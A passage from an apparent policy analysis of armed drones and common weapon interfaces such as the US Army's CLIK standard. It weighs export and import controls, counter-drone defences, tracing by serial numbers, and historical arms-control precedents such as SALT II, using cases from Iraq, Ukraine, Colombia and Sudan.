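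Some commanders want weapons to be a normal option for drones. *Small drone live-fire sorties accelerate Army drone dominance* (Rider, 2025) describes guidance from General Randy George, then the US Army's chief of staff, that drones should have lethal payloads. The guidance is summarized by Troy Brannon, an Army weapons specialist, and it is unclear from his summary whether George meant every model.

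Supporters also point out that adversaries already have these weapons. This is clearly true of Russia. It is a strong reason for an army to arm its drones, but a weaker reason to publish a common interface that anyone can copy.

### The Army's rail for drones

The best-documented interface of this kind is the Picatinny Common Lethality Integration Kit (CLIK), from the US Army's Armaments Center at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey. The name refers to the Picatinny rail, a grooved metal strip on a rifle. A soldier can clamp a sight or torch to the rail regardless of who made the accessory or the rifle. Everstine, in *U.S. Army Outlines Drone-Weapon Common Interface*, calls the rail ubiquitous and writes that the Army wants to repeat its success with drones.

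A rifle sight can work with only a clamp connecting it to the rifle, but a drone's weapon may also need electricity and commands from the operator, so CLIK covers more than the rail does. *Lethal unmanned aerial systems* (DiMartino, Sebasto and Kowal, 2025) describes CLIK as defining the mechanical attachment, the power and data connections, and the safety-critical links between the ground station, the drone and the weapon. The goal, according to DEVCOM Armaments Center's *Design Standard for Picatinny Common Lethality Integration Kit (CLIK)* (2025), is to let a soldier "move, mix and match different payloads on different platforms" without certifying each combination separately.

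The standard has four levels of integration. At level 1 the drone only holds the payload, which has its own power, radio and ground station. The drone supplies power at level 2 and communications at level 3, where the operator can control the drone and payload from one ground station. At level 4 the drone and payload would also share sensors, but the 2025 version doesn't fully describe this.

CLIK has worked in demonstrations. At Fort Rucker in August 2025, Army operators flew 180 drone sorties, 17 of them with lethal payloads, and Rider reports that CLIK connected various commercial drones to weapons the Army already owned. The Army's safety staff still assessed the risks of every munition before the event, so CLIK had not removed the need for case-by-case checks. The Army's accounts of the programme give no figure for the time or money it saves.

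By late 2026 CLIK was a public standard that the U.S. Army was still testing. In January the Army asked companies to estimate prices for about 1,000 units and planned to issue a draft request for proposals in the summer (U.S. Army, *Uncrewed Aerial System (UAS) Munition Payload Interface Solution*, 2026). In May it offered small companies up to $150,000 each to plan how their payloads would use the interface. *Drone Dominance ‘R’ Us* (Barth, 2026) reported in August that a set of interchangeable warheads had passed a test in the spring and that more tests would follow. According to *Picatinny Arsenal hosts Picatinny CLIK Industry Day to advance UAS payload integration* (Kowal, 2025), the Army planned to move CLIK out of development in 2027.

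### Competing standards

NATO doesn't appear to have an equivalent. Its STANAG 4586 agreement standardises drone control systems so that allies can share aircraft and information, but it doesn't cover how weapons are attached. An official standard could take years. Shephard's *NATO looks for answers to overcome standards hurdles and improve procurement* describes the alliance's standards committees as slow-moving.

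Two German companies are trying to start a European standard themselves. Safronov (2026) reports in *Versatile Weapons for Drones* that Cerberon Defence Systems and Dynamit Nobel Defence tested their Modular Lethality Kit in November with the German armed forces' technical centre for weapons. The kit combines a warhead from an existing grenade launcher with a standard safety system. Armed forces could buy it separately from the drone, and the companies are already fitting it to aircraft from several German manufacturers.

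Commercial firms also sell payload interfaces. The Norwegian company Tundra Drone calls its product "the Picatinny rail for drones", according to James (2026) in *Modular Drone Payload Platform Launches for UK Defence & Public Safety*. Its British distributor offers the same system to soldiers, emergency services and infrastructure inspectors, with modules including floodlights, loudspeakers, a laser and a device that drops supplies. In October the American gunmaker SIG SAUER showed SPINE, a patented interface that Soldier Systems (2026) describes as suitable for both sensors and weapons.

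These products undermine the aim of a common interface. An army that adopts a patented connector may become dependent on the connector's owner instead of a drone manufacturer. Competition between standards also limits the danger from any one of them, since a stolen German module may not fit an American drone.

### Spending on defence instead

Defence against drones has a big advantage over export controls because it doesn't depend on where the drone or its weapon came from. A radar can detect a drone made entirely from unlisted Chinese parts, and a concrete shelter protects a plane from a home-made bomb just as well as from a licensed one.

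The 2026 football World Cup was a large test of such defences at civilian events. ABC News' *All 78 World Cup matches have counter-drone technology* (2026) reports that the authorities had equipment at every match in the United States. The FBI detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter the no-drone zones around the venues, or about 20 per match, and seized more than 700, according to Putman (2026), in *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, declared that there had been zero incidents at the 78 matches. (Patel (2026), in *Trump put on a security masterclass for FIFA World Cup*, was praising an operation in which his own agency took part.)

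The figures show that the authorities could find many drones and often recover them. But most of the pilots were probably careless fans or people who wanted a good video, so the figures don't show how well the defences would have worked against an attack. They also leave out undetected drones. In *How the World Cup became a ‘forcing function’ for drone security*, Teale (2026) reports that some of those involved found the rollout a little "chaotic", although experts thought it had made states and cities plan more seriously.

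This protection was expensive. The Federal Emergency Management Agency gave the eleven host states and the Washington area $250 million for counter-drone work, or about $3.2 million per match. Some of the money was for other events, and much of the equipment will remain useful, but the total excludes what the FBI and other federal agencies spent. A country can more easily afford this for a few weeks at eleven stadiums than all year at every school, power station and airport.

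Airports already need defences against armed drones. In early August 2026, a drone loaded with explosives targeted Leipzig-Halle Airport in Germany. Lee (2026), in *Technological Sophistication of Drones and Required Interoperability*, writes that the authorities defused the drone and that investigators found debris from other drones nearby. German officials suspected Russian military intelligence. The incident was not a clear success for air defence, because a drone that needs defusing has usually come down intact.

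Armies face many more drones at once. If a defence stops each drone with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of n drones gets through is:

1 − pⁿ

If ten drones attack a defence that stops 90% of drones, at least one will get through about 65% of the time. The risk may be higher, because a large group can use up the defender's ammunition or attention. The U.S. Army's *Fighting Autonomy with Autonomy* calls the Army's current air defences inadequate for the drone threat to its ground units. It recommends better software for the sensors and weapons soldiers already have, rather than expensive new systems.

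The cost of each shot also matters. When about twenty Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, NATO fighters shot down only a few, with missiles that cost far more than the drones, many of which were foam and plywood decoys. Manufacturers are trying to close this gap. Ruitenberg's *Babcock, Frankenburg plan launcher for ‘smallest’ anti-drone missile* (2026) reports that the Estonian company Frankenburg has set a target of making missile systems ten times cheaper. Guns have cheaper ammunition, but the guns are expensive. Military Embedded Systems' *Counter-drone remote weapon systems from EOS ordered by UAE* reports a single order worth $124 million.

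Allowing modular weapons may strengthen the defence this approach relies on, because an army that can put a suitable weapon on any available drone has more interceptors. At Fort Rucker one armed drone destroyed another in flight, and the TRV-150 later did the same with guided rockets in Florida.

Defenders want common interfaces too. The British defence ministry developed SAPIENT, a standard that lets sensors from different manufacturers work together and combines their data before an operator sees it. sUAS News' *From UK prototype to Nato standard* (2026) reports that NATO has adopted it.

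Governments are also buying defences faster. On 5 November, NATO (2026) launched a marketplace for counter-drone equipment that aims to allow procurement in one day (Cazalet, 2026, *Procurement in one day*). Faster buying is useful only if buyers know what works, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *Europe's UAS and Counter-UAS Reset* notes that vendors test and validate their products in very different ways. The European Commission has proposed a common testing method and a counter-drone centre by early 2027. Until these are in place, some customers may be able to order equipment before they can compare it.

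Protecting sites physically is probably more reliable than defences that depend on warning. In June 2025 Ukraine hid drones in lorries, drove them close to Russian air bases and attacked bombers parked in the open. American officials estimated that about ten were destroyed. Radar gives little warning of a drone launched from just outside the fence, but a hardened shelter can protect aircraft without any.

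Even people who think defence deserves most of the money have a reason to keep some controls, because controls can make defence easier without completely stopping the spread of armed drones. In the example above, a parts shortage that cut the attack from ten drones to five would reduce the chance of a breach from 65% to 41%.

### When someone else has the module

A common interface works for anyone who holds both the weapon and a compatible drone, so the standard that cuts the army's work from 200 projects to 30 also saves work for a thief. A militia that captures a weapon made for one unusual drone also needs that drone or an engineer who can adapt another, but if the weapon follows a widely used standard, any compliant aircraft will do.

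The US Army has made CLIK's technical documents public. The Army says it restricts some of its other drone interface specifications to people eligible to receive export-controlled material. Publishing the documents attracts the small suppliers the Army wants, but a foreign company could also use them to build a compatible drone without permission. Export law still covers the weapons.

There is good evidence that military weapons get diverted. In 2017 Conflict Armament Research traced an anti-tank missile that went from a factory in the European Union, through a sale to the United States, to Islamic State fighters in about two months. There is no comparable evidence that a common drone interface makes diversion worse, which isn't surprising because CLIK is still in testing. Armed groups have dropped grenades from hobby drones for years without a standard interface. The interface would probably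 matter most to a group that had captured sophisticated weapons but had no engineers.

Supporters can reply that a shared interface is also a good place to put safeguards. An army could require every weapon to identify itself to the drone, work only after an authorised unit had approved the pairing, and record each use. The army would have to design these checks only once, instead of persuading every manufacturer to develop its own.

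Some of the technology exists. Barth describes a CLIK safety device that recognises which warhead a soldier has installed and adjusts its safety settings accordingly. The design standard's contents list includes identification markings, electronic identifiers for payloads and platforms, and safety circuits, but has no heading for authorising users or keeping records. The published features are meant to prevent accidents and make swapping easier, and the accident protection will work equally well for a thief.

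Integration level 1 poses another difficulty because the drone and weapon exchange no data, so the drone cannot check authorisation. An army that wanted to require authorisation in every case would have to build the check into the weapon or give up level 1, the simplest and cheapest form of the standard.

The United States has used coded locks on nuclear weapons since the 1960s, but those weapons are few, expensive and closely guarded. A lock on a cheap munition has to cost very little and work under jamming, and soldiers would distrust it as they would a targeting computer that needs activation codes.

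Records of sales are easier to keep. By October 2026, 29 countries and other partners had joined the US Army's online marketplaces for drones and counter-drone systems. According to an Army announcement published by Soldier Systems, purchases take days instead of months and remain government-to-government sales. If CLIK weapons go on sale there, the Army will at least know each weapon's first buyer.

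## Which part is hardest to obtain

A control works best on a part that is hard to replace. If a militia can get another drone within a week, a shop that refuses to sell it one delays it by only a week. To arm a civilian drone, a group needs an aircraft, a weapon, someone who can join the two, and a supply network of buyers, couriers and bank accounts. An army at war usually has plenty of ammunition but may run short of aircraft. A gang is more likely to be short of weapons, because it can order aircraft online but has to make or steal its bombs.

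| Case | Aircraft | Weapon | Who put them together | What interrupted supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, 2016–17 | Mostly shop-bought quadcopters | Grenades and home-made bombs | The group's own workshops | Air strikes and loss of territory |
| Heavy farm-type drones, Ukraine | Crop sprayers, then Ukrainian-built models | Army munitions | Soldiers and volunteers, then manufacturers | Sales stops and export limits, only partly |
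| Small racing drones, Ukraine | Local assembly, largely from Chinese parts | Army munitions | Soldiers and volunteers, then manufacturers | Export limits, only partly |
| Criminal and guerrilla groups, Latin America | Shop-bought drones, some now home-made | Mostly home-made bombs | Former fighters and hired technicians | Seizures and import limits, with no clear effect |

### How many groups have armed drones

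The conflict monitor ACLED counts 469 non-state armed groups that used drones in an attack at least once in the five years to 2025. According to ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), 58 of them did so for the first time in 2025, and groups operated drones in at least 17 countries that year. A single seller or instructor is unlikely to have served all 469 groups. A gang that dropped one grenade counts the same as an insurgency that flies drones every day, so the total is a better measure of how easily groups can start than of how much harm they do.

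Colombia has some of the most detailed figures on harm, but they don't agree. *Sistemas de aeronaves no tripuladas (UAS) con cargas explosivas* (2026), a UN Mine Action Service paper, gives the defence ministry's count of effective attacks on the security forces, which rose from 61 in 2024 to 333 in 2025. ACLED's figures, as reported by The Guardian, are 38 and 149. The defence minister spoke of 8,000 attacks in 2025, according to eNCA's *Colombia restricts import of drones used in explosives attacks*. If that number includes every attempt, about one in 24 was effective. The government said drones killed 20 people that year and wounded nearly 300.

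The ombudswoman's office recorded 121 attacks between January and May 2026. They killed 21 people and wounded 145, so at least 100 of the attacks killed nobody. About a third of the people hit were civilians, according to B.T.'s *Guerillaer i Colombia mere end fordobler droneangreb i 2026* (2026). UNMAS's *Flash Update* (2026) also reports 121 attacks, of which 72 were aimed at the army or police, 14 at homes and three at schools.

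Africa has fewer recorded attacks, but they are also increasing. ADF Magazine reports nearly 60 by insurgents in 2025, almost three times as many as the year before.

### The Islamic State in Iraq and Syria

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, first killed with a drone in October 2016, when a bomb hidden inside one exploded as two Kurdish soldiers examined it. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) puts the peak at 60 to more than 100 attacks a month in spring 2017, during the battle for Mosul. Military officials believed the attacks killed more than a dozen people. Many more were wounded, and a surgeon in Mosul estimated that his hospital alone was receiving at least ten victims a day.

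Islamic State got most of its small drones from ordinary shops. Conflict Armament Research's *Procurement Networks Behind Islamic State Improvised Weapon Programmes* (2020) documents 28 quadcopters recovered from the group's forces and traces seven of them to distributors in Kuwait, Lebanon, Singapore, Turkey and Uzbekistan. One came from a batch sent to a small electronics shop in Dubai, which sold quadcopters one at a time for cash and kept no record of the buyers. Scattered purchases probably suited the group, because a bulk order would have required a large bank transfer that investigators could trace.

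Some of its buyers were much less discreet. Siful Haque Sujan, a Bangladeshi who ran technology companies in Wales before joining the group, ordered drone parts from North America under false names. On one day in March 2015, he placed twelve identical $1,376 orders for parts with one company, for delivery to a Turkish city about an hour's drive from territory the group held. The purchases appear to have been legal, but a careful seller would surely have questioned them.

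An air strike killed Sujan in December 2015, and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several of his associates. Spanish police said his brother then rebuilt the business through a new company in Spain, which used the same suppliers and contacts until more arrests in September 2017. The group's first lethal drone attack came ten months after Sujan's death, so losing one network did not stop the programme. Rassler also found no overlap between the network's known suppliers and the sellers of nine drones recovered in Iraq, which suggests the group had other networks.

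Neither the weapons nor the skill to attach them seems to have been scarce. The drones dropped grenades and other small munitions, and when the group ran short of one kind it used another. By one description, its method of attaching them was simple enough for a "sophisticated high schooler". The group was more unusual in its organisation, which included workshops, pilot training and standard forms for reporting each mission, and it needed territory to keep all this running.

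It lost that territory in 2017. Over the summer, American aircraft destroyed drone stores, workshops and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders who US officials said had obtained, armed or distributed the drones. Iraqi forces retook Mosul in July. By September, reported sightings had fallen to seven for the month.

DJI had meanwhile added no-fly zones to its software. By late April they covered large parts of Iraq and Syria, and in May DJI announced that owners would have to activate their drones through its website. The no-fly zones, the air strikes and the loss of territory came within a few months of each other, so the monthly totals can't separate their effects. If DJI's measures did cause the decline, that would be excellent evidence for safeguards inside the aircraft. The counts are also rough. A soldier fighting the group near Raqqa said in June that drones were bombing his side's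 positions 15 or 16 times a day, which is far more than 100 a month from one front alone. The group also built some of its own drones, which never had DJI's software.

The group did much worse when it tried to build a better aircraft. From 2015 its engineers tried to develop large, fast drones with jet engines, using designs and parts they bought from abroad. A clearance team found a finished engine in Mosul, but Conflict Armament Research found no evidence that the group ever fielded an aircraft big enough to carry it. Unlike a small quadcopter, a large, fast drone was not easy to replace. This supports keeping performance limits on bigger aircraft, although one failed project could have had many causes.

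### Explosives rules in Turkey

The ingredients for the group's explosives were easier to trace than its drones because the group bought them by the tonne. A mobile-phone business in Şanlıurfa, Turkey, bought six tonnes of an industrial material used mainly in paint. Sujan had drone parts sent to the same business. Conflict Armament Research found no evidence that traders at businesses shared by several supply chains knew whom they were supplying, but it considers these businesses a good place for police to interrupt several chains at once.

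Turkey also tried restricting the goods. In April 2015 journalists photographed porters carrying sacks of high-nitrate fertiliser, prized by bomb-makers, into a Syrian town controlled by Islamic State. The authorities then reportedly closed that crossing to fertiliser. In an internal document, Islamic State complained that this had blocked a shipment of 125 tonnes. In October Turkey required fertiliser dealers to identify their customers and report their sales, and in June 2016 it suspended domestic sales of the high-nitrate type.

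The drone campaign peaked almost a year later. This is a poor test of the rules, because the group already had stocks and could have found other suppliers, and the rules may have prevented other bombings. But rules on bulk chemicals are much better suited to truck bombs, and were never likely to do much about small drones, which need very little explosive. In 2019 Colombian forces reported a charge of 600 g on drones they had stopped. At that rate, 100 attacks a month would use 60 kg, about 1/2,000 of the weight of the blocked fertiliser shipment.

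### Farm drones and racing drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's soldiers get their explosives from their own government, an advantage the Islamic State's drone workshops lacked. Their heavy multirotors, at first crop-spraying drones and later purpose-built Ukrainian models, drop mortar shells and mines. Their small first-person-view drones derive from hobby racing and usually carry a warhead. The weapons for both types come from army stocks or the army's suppliers, so a foreign government can do little about these drones by licensing launchers.

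The skill needed to convert drones was also widespread. Soldiers and volunteers did the early conversions in small workshops, and Ukrainian companies later took over much of the work. Righetti and Boulanin credit 3D printing and open hardware with making conversion easier.

The aircraft is probably the scarcest part, because an army that loses drones every day needs a constant supply of motors, batteries and radios, many of which come from China. Heavy drones should be more vulnerable than small ones if a supplier refuses to sell, since fewer companies make suitable airframes and each lost aircraft costs more. A racing drone is built from fairly standard parts, so if one manufacturer stops selling a motor, another usually sells something similar.

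DJI's decision to stop sales in Russia and Ukraine in 2022 was a test of supply restrictions, but nobody knows how many drones the two armies would have had without it. They bought DJI's drones abroad and switched to other models. China's export limits reach further because they apply to every exporter in the country, including sellers of some parts, but they also gave Ukraine a strong reason to make its own components. For an army this determined, supply restrictions have mostly meant higher costs and delays. Ukraine's allies would see those delays as harmful, so the case supports the argument of countries that want to adopt modular weapons openly.

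### Criminal groups in Latin America

Criminal groups in Latin America use drones in much the same way as the Islamic State did. The Jalisco New Generation Cartel in Mexico has a dedicated drone unit that watches and attacks its rivals, according to Solace Global's *Rise in Drone Warfare by Non State Actors in 2025* (2025). When police in Rio de Janeiro raided the Comando Vermelho gang in 2025, its members dropped bombs on them from drones, Paddy Ginn writes in an article for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime. Ginn adds that European gangs also get drones diverted from the war in Ukraine.

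In Colombia most of the aircraft are small commercial models. UNMAS reports that they typically fly for 22 to 60 minutes and carry up to 5 kg. None of them would therefore meet the current American export threshold of three hours' endurance, and only some would have met the old half-hour threshold. Built-in safeguards don't look much more promising, because the groups recruit technicians who can get around the manufacturer's software restrictions.

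The groups' advantage is their experience with explosives. Factions that rejected Colombia's 2016 peace agreement recruited bomb-makers trained during half a century of war. Shops worldwide sell similar drones, but Colombia has far more drone attacks than most countries, so access to a drone can't be the main difference between a violent group and a hobbyist. Still, the work is often crude. UNMAS notes that some drones are overloaded and release their bombs by accident.

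Other groups seem able to learn the same skills. Some Mexican and Colombian volunteers have reportedly joined Ukraine's international legion to get drone training. Rassler told ADF Magazine's *Drone Terror Rising* (2026) that extremists' innovations in Africa are "mostly homegrown", and these groups study footage from Ukraine on YouTube and Instagram. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) describes groups in Myanmar sharing what they know through decentralised networks. A government can't license this kind of knowledge, and most of it is already public.

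### Colombia's import rule

Colombia has tried to make the aircraft itself harder to get. Since 11 January 2026 importers have had to declare drones and their parts in advance and bring them in through Bogotá's main airport or the ports of the Cartagena customs region. Nobody may import a drone by post or express courier. Comisión Fílmica de Colombia's *New resolution regarding the entry of drones into the national territory* (2026) explains the rule to film crews, who are among the many lawful users it affects. The customs authority's draft, DIAN's *Proyecto Resolución 000000* (2025), gives the aim as stopping the illegal entry of drones that armed groups use.

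The Ideas for Peace Foundation, a Colombian think tank, counted 323 drone attacks between January and September 2026, 95% more than in the same months of 2025, according to ABC News' *Colombia races to counter a surge in drone bomb attacks by armed groups* (2026).

That comparison makes the rule look worse than it should, because some of the growth came before January. A presentation hosted by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, lists 162 attacks on the security forces in the first seven months of 2025. If the ministry's total of 333 for the year uses the same definition, there were 171 in the last five months, or about 34 a month, close to the foundation's 2026 figure of about 36. However, the foundation seems to count fewer attacks than the government. Its total for the first nine months of 2025 must have been about 166, barely more than the government had recorded by the end of July.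 On the government's definition, the 2026 rate would probably be well above 36, so attacks very likely increased even compared with late 2025.

This doesn't prove the rule did nothing. Peace talks had collapsed, the armed forces had stepped up air strikes, and a new president began a crackdown in August, any of which could have led to more attacks. The groups may also have stockpiled drones, and Colombia has long land borders that smugglers know well. A better test would compare black-market drone prices, or the models police recovered, before and after January.

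There is some evidence that armed groups have begun making drones instead of importing them. In late November, police in Pasto seized three 3D printers that they said a guerrilla faction was using to make drone and bomb parts. Camilo Mendoza, a security consultant and retired air force major, told the Associated Press that groups had learned to make drones as legal imports became harder. He also thought making them was "much cheaper". One raid is weak evidence of a national trend, and a 3D printer can't make batteries or radio chips, so the groups presumably still need imported parts. But if Mendoza is right, the rule may have pushed them towards a source of drones that customs officers can't see.

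### Small bombs and guided weapons

Sudan's civil war shows how much more damage drones can do when states supply them. At least 2,670 people, including fighters, died in drone attacks there in 2025, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). Deaths rose by 600% in a year and attacks by 81%, so the average attack killed almost four times as many people as before. Better weapons are one likely reason, although attackers may also have chosen more crowded targets. ACLED says the army's drone technology comes from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt, and that its opponent, the Rapid Support Forces, gets drones through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates. The UAE denies arming them.

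A few governments could therefore do a lot to reduce the killing in Sudan. Export controls on large drones and their weapons would give them the legal means, but some of these governments are the suppliers.

Guided rockets such as those on the TRV-150 also come from a state supply chain. An armed group might steal a few or get them from a friendly government, but it would struggle to make the guidance systems. The case for controlling the attachment is strong because the group can replace the cargo drone much more easily than the rocket. Performance limits are still worth keeping for the largest aircraft.

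These controls can do little about home-made bombs on small drones. It is better to target the people and the supply network, and sellers could help by questioning orders as odd as Sujan's. Arrests alone may give only a few months' relief, so potential victims also need defences. Colombia is struggling to provide them. Its previous government announced a national anti-drone shield, estimated to cost $1.8 billion, but never built it. The current government has called the project financially and technically unworkable and is looking for another system.

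## Whether a changing combination can be identified and inspected

Controls on a scarce part are useful only if officials can find out who bought it and what it is attached to. Both are difficult with drones because owners keep changing the parts.

Identifying a drone and inspecting it require different kinds of evidence. A serial number may help a detective find out who owned a wrecked drone. An inspector at an airfield who wants to know what a drone can do today needs to know its payload, which neither a serial number nor remote identification describes.

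### Marking rifles and drones

Police can trace a rifle because one part, usually the receiver that houses the firing mechanism, carries its main serial number. Under the International Tracing Instrument, a 2005 UN agreement, manufacturers mark each weapon with their name, their country and a unique number. Police who recover the weapon can then ask other governments for its sales history.

In a 2026 article for the Global Initiative, Ginn argues that existing arms controls can't cope with drones because drones have "no permanent identity". An owner can replace every part separately, including the software. The parts may also come lawfully from different sellers, so there is no sale of a complete weapon for the Arms Trade Treaty and the UN's small-arms agreements to control, as they were written to do.

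Ginn wants investigators to combine physical serial numbers with digital identifiers, purchase histories, communications data, and records of firmware (the software built into a device), operators and their controllers. He also proposes new international offences, modelled on the UN's Firearms Protocol, for illicit modification, brokering and deliberate tampering with digital identifiers.

These records would be useful for factory-made drones, whose manufacturers already keep some of them, but much less useful for a drone that runs open flight software, because its builder can install a fresh copy with no history. The offence of modifying a drone would need a narrow definition, since farmers and hobbyists routinely modify theirs. Tampering with an identifier is a better basis for an offence because few people have an innocent reason to do it.

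Ginn's comparison also makes rifles look easier to trace than they are. *Technological Developments in Small Arms* (Nicolin, Domit and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, cites an expert estimate that 20–40% of international trace requests identify the weapon wrongly or incompletely. For example, officers confuse the letter I with the numeral 1 or copy the wrong number. Some governments are also unwilling to answer requests, which no marking system will fix.

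Modular rifles pose a problem much like the one Ginn describes. Their receivers come in two halves, and owners can fit barrels and other parts from different manufacturers, sometimes in different countries. If one country requires a serial number on the upper half and another requires it on the lower half, a criminal may be able to combine the two unmarked halves into a working rifle with no serial number. More often, the parts have numbers that don't match, and police can trace them only if someone recorded each number.

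Nicolin and colleagues describe several fixes. Manufacturers could put "(1)" before the main serial number and "(2)" before the number on another part, and all makers of parts for the same model could follow one marking plan. Police could attach photographs to trace requests so that experts can correct mistakes. Interpol's tracing database can already handle separately numbered parts. But recording every part would add a lot of work, and some governments may not be able to manage it.

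Governments have made slow progress on marking modular weapons. They discussed it at a UN meeting in 2015 and agreed only in 2024 to set up a technical expert group. The group met in June 2026 and will meet again in 2028, and it can make recommendations only by consensus. Arms Trade Treaty members are at an even earlier stage with the list of weapons their treaty covers. Control Arms' *CSP12 Document Summaries* (2026) records a suggestion that they informally discuss gaps in that list.

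Drone manufacturers could copy the practice of marking one main part. The flight controller is probably the best choice, since a drone can't fly without one and it often stores flight records. But it is small, cheap and easy to replace. The airframe is harder to swap, but a workshop can make one without a number.

It may be better to number several parts and give up on finding a single identity. Conflict Armament Research traced seven of the 28 Islamic State quadcopters it documented to distributors, or 25%. If a drone had four numbered parts from different sellers, and investigators had a 25% chance of tracing each one, the chance of at least one successful trace would be:

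1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%

The true figure would be lower if the same careful buyer had bought all four parts for cash. Still, a drone built from many parts can give investigators more leads than a rifle with one serial number. Each lead goes back to a purchase, but the buyer may not be the person who carried out the attack.

### Guns on liners and bombs on airliners

Diplomats dealt with convertible civilian vehicles long before drones. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the warships of five naval powers, which could have evaded it by preparing ocean liners for war. Article XIV therefore banned peacetime preparations to turn merchant ships into warships, except that owners could stiffen the decks to take guns of up to 6 inches (152 mm) in calibre.

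A large gun on a liner would have been easy to see, but a stiffened deck would not, and the treaty gave nobody the right to go aboard and check. The ban also depended on the purpose of the work, and a shipowner might have innocent reasons for strengthening a deck. Even so, the exception allowed a useful conversion. In 1939 Britain armed dozens of liners, mostly with old 6-inch guns. These ships could deal with unarmed merchant ships but not real warships, and two German battleships sank one of them, the *Rawalpindi*, that November.

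The treaty expired at the end of 1936. Under its successor, the 1936 *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, the United States, France and Britain agreed to exchange information about naval construction, but Japan did not join. In 1939 Japanese shipyards began two large liners that the navy had helped to pay for and design, with stronger decks and more height between decks. Both ships entered service in 1942 as aircraft carriers. This didn't break the expired treaty, but it shows how much of a conversion a shipyard could complete before the ship looked like a weapon.

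Aircraft were a harder problem at the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932. Several governments wanted to abolish bombers, but an airline could convert its larger passenger aircraft into crude bombers. The problem would get worse as disarmament succeeded, because twenty converted airliners matter little against an air force with 500 bombers but could be decisive against a country that has scrapped its bombers.

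France proposed putting civil aviation under international control. Britain's 1933 draft treaty aimed to abolish military aircraft if governments could find an effective way to supervise civilian ones, but they never found one. Germany left the disarmament talks in October 1933, and the talks wound down the following year without a treaty. In 1936 German crews bombed targets in Spain from the Junkers Ju 52, better known as an airliner.

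The conference failed mainly because France and Germany could not agree about security, so its failure is weak evidence that supervision was impossible. But the delegates were right that a rule on bombers would also require a rule on airliners, and that airlines would dislike it.

### Differences that a satellite could see

The United States and the Soviet Union found a more practical answer in SALT II, the nuclear arms treaty they signed in June 1979. The treaty limited heavy bombers, but both countries also used similar aircraft for other work. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) therefore exempted an aircraft of a bomber type from the limits if it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it could not do a bomber's job. Each side would check for these differences with its own satellites and other technical means, and the treaty barred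 deliberate concealment.

The Soviet Union, for example, had 31 Myasishchev tankers that were almost the same as its Myasishchev bombers. It agreed to make visible functional changes to the tankers within six months of the treaty's entry into force, so that they clearly could not carry out a bomber's mission.

The treaty used an easier test to distinguish existing heavy bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles from those that didn't. Any externally visible difference was enough, even one that didn't affect what the aircraft could carry. The United States added a distinctive rounded fairing to the wing roots of its missile-carrying B-52Gs. The fairing served as a label, which was acceptable because both sides already counted the aircraft as heavy bombers.

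SALT II also treated all unmanned aircraft of a type as weapon carriers once a country had tested or deployed one of them to deliver weapons. Unarmed drones had to look different from cruise missiles, and neither side could convert them into cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 km, or convert such missiles into unarmed drones. Under a similar rule for small drones, every T-150 would have counted as a weapon carrier after the TRV-150 first fired a rocket, including those that had only carried water, unless the manufacturer gave the unarmed ones a visibly different design.

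Robert O'Neill explains in his preface to a monograph by Huisken that nobody could reliably determine a cruise missile's range or warhead type by inspecting its exterior, watching its test flights or noting what carried it. The Soviet Backfire bomber raised a different problem, because its range depended partly on whether it could refuel in flight. The Soviet Union promised not to give it intercontinental range by refuelling or any other means, and removed the refuelling probes, but mechanics could put them back. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* questioned whether American policymakers fully appreciated the aircraft's strategic implications.

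Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified SALT II. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*, the United States still kept to the treaty's limits for seven years, while often accusing the Soviet Union of violations. It dismantled old missile submarines as it converted more B-52s. Under the earlier SALT I agreement, the US Navy had laid out pieces of scrapped submarines on docks for Soviet satellites to photograph, according to Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*.

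In November 1986 the United States deliberately exceeded the SALT II limit with its 131st B-52 equipped to carry cruise missiles. The aircraft landed in Texas with the fittings and internal equipment for 12 missiles, but no missiles. It counted toward the limit because crews could now load missiles quickly. The treaty in effect controlled the interface between aircraft and missile, which was easier to monitor than the missiles themselves.

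The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260* shows that Reagan blamed the limit's failure on Soviet noncompliance and the continuing build-up of Soviet nuclear forces. Gaps in satellite monitoring did not cause the failure, and the method of telling aircraft apart had worked reasonably well while both governments wanted it to.

Using visible differences to tell armed aircraft from unarmed ones would be much harder with small drones than with heavy bombers. Heavy bombers were huge, few and based at known airfields, and converting one took weeks in a hangar. Ukraine alone is receiving 50,000 Shrike drones under one contract, and a soldier can attach a payload indoors in minutes. Visible differences remain useful for large drones, such as the unarmed Predator XP.

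### Missiles in shipping containers

Cargo ships can again be converted into armed ships, with much less preparation than Article XIV's drafters had in mind. In 2010, a Russian company began marketing a cruise missile launcher that fits inside a standard shipping container. Iran announced in 2024 that it had fired ballistic missiles from a converted container ship, and the US Navy has its own container-sized launcher. In December 2025, photographs from Shanghai showed a Chinese cargo ship with radar, a defensive gun and rows of containerised launch tubes, apparently enough for about 60 missiles.

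The photographs don't show that the Chinese system works. A ship with radar and a gun on deck is not well disguised, but a single closed launcher would be hard to spot among thousands of ordinary containers. A container ship's deck is already strong enough to hold a heavy box, so a shipyard may not need to make any changes that an inspector could later find. The ship also needs information about its targets, but it can get this through a satellite link, which merchant ships already have.

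Older law dealt with converted ships by requiring governments to declare them. A 1907 Hague convention requires a merchant ship that becomes a warship to carry its country's external warship markings, have a naval commander and a crew under military discipline, and appear on the list of warships as soon as possible. Declaration protects real merchant ships, because an enemy who suspects that any container ship could fire missiles has a reason to attack them all. But a government that wants surprise has an incentive not to declare the ship until it has fired.

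### 39 approvals or 1,200 combinations

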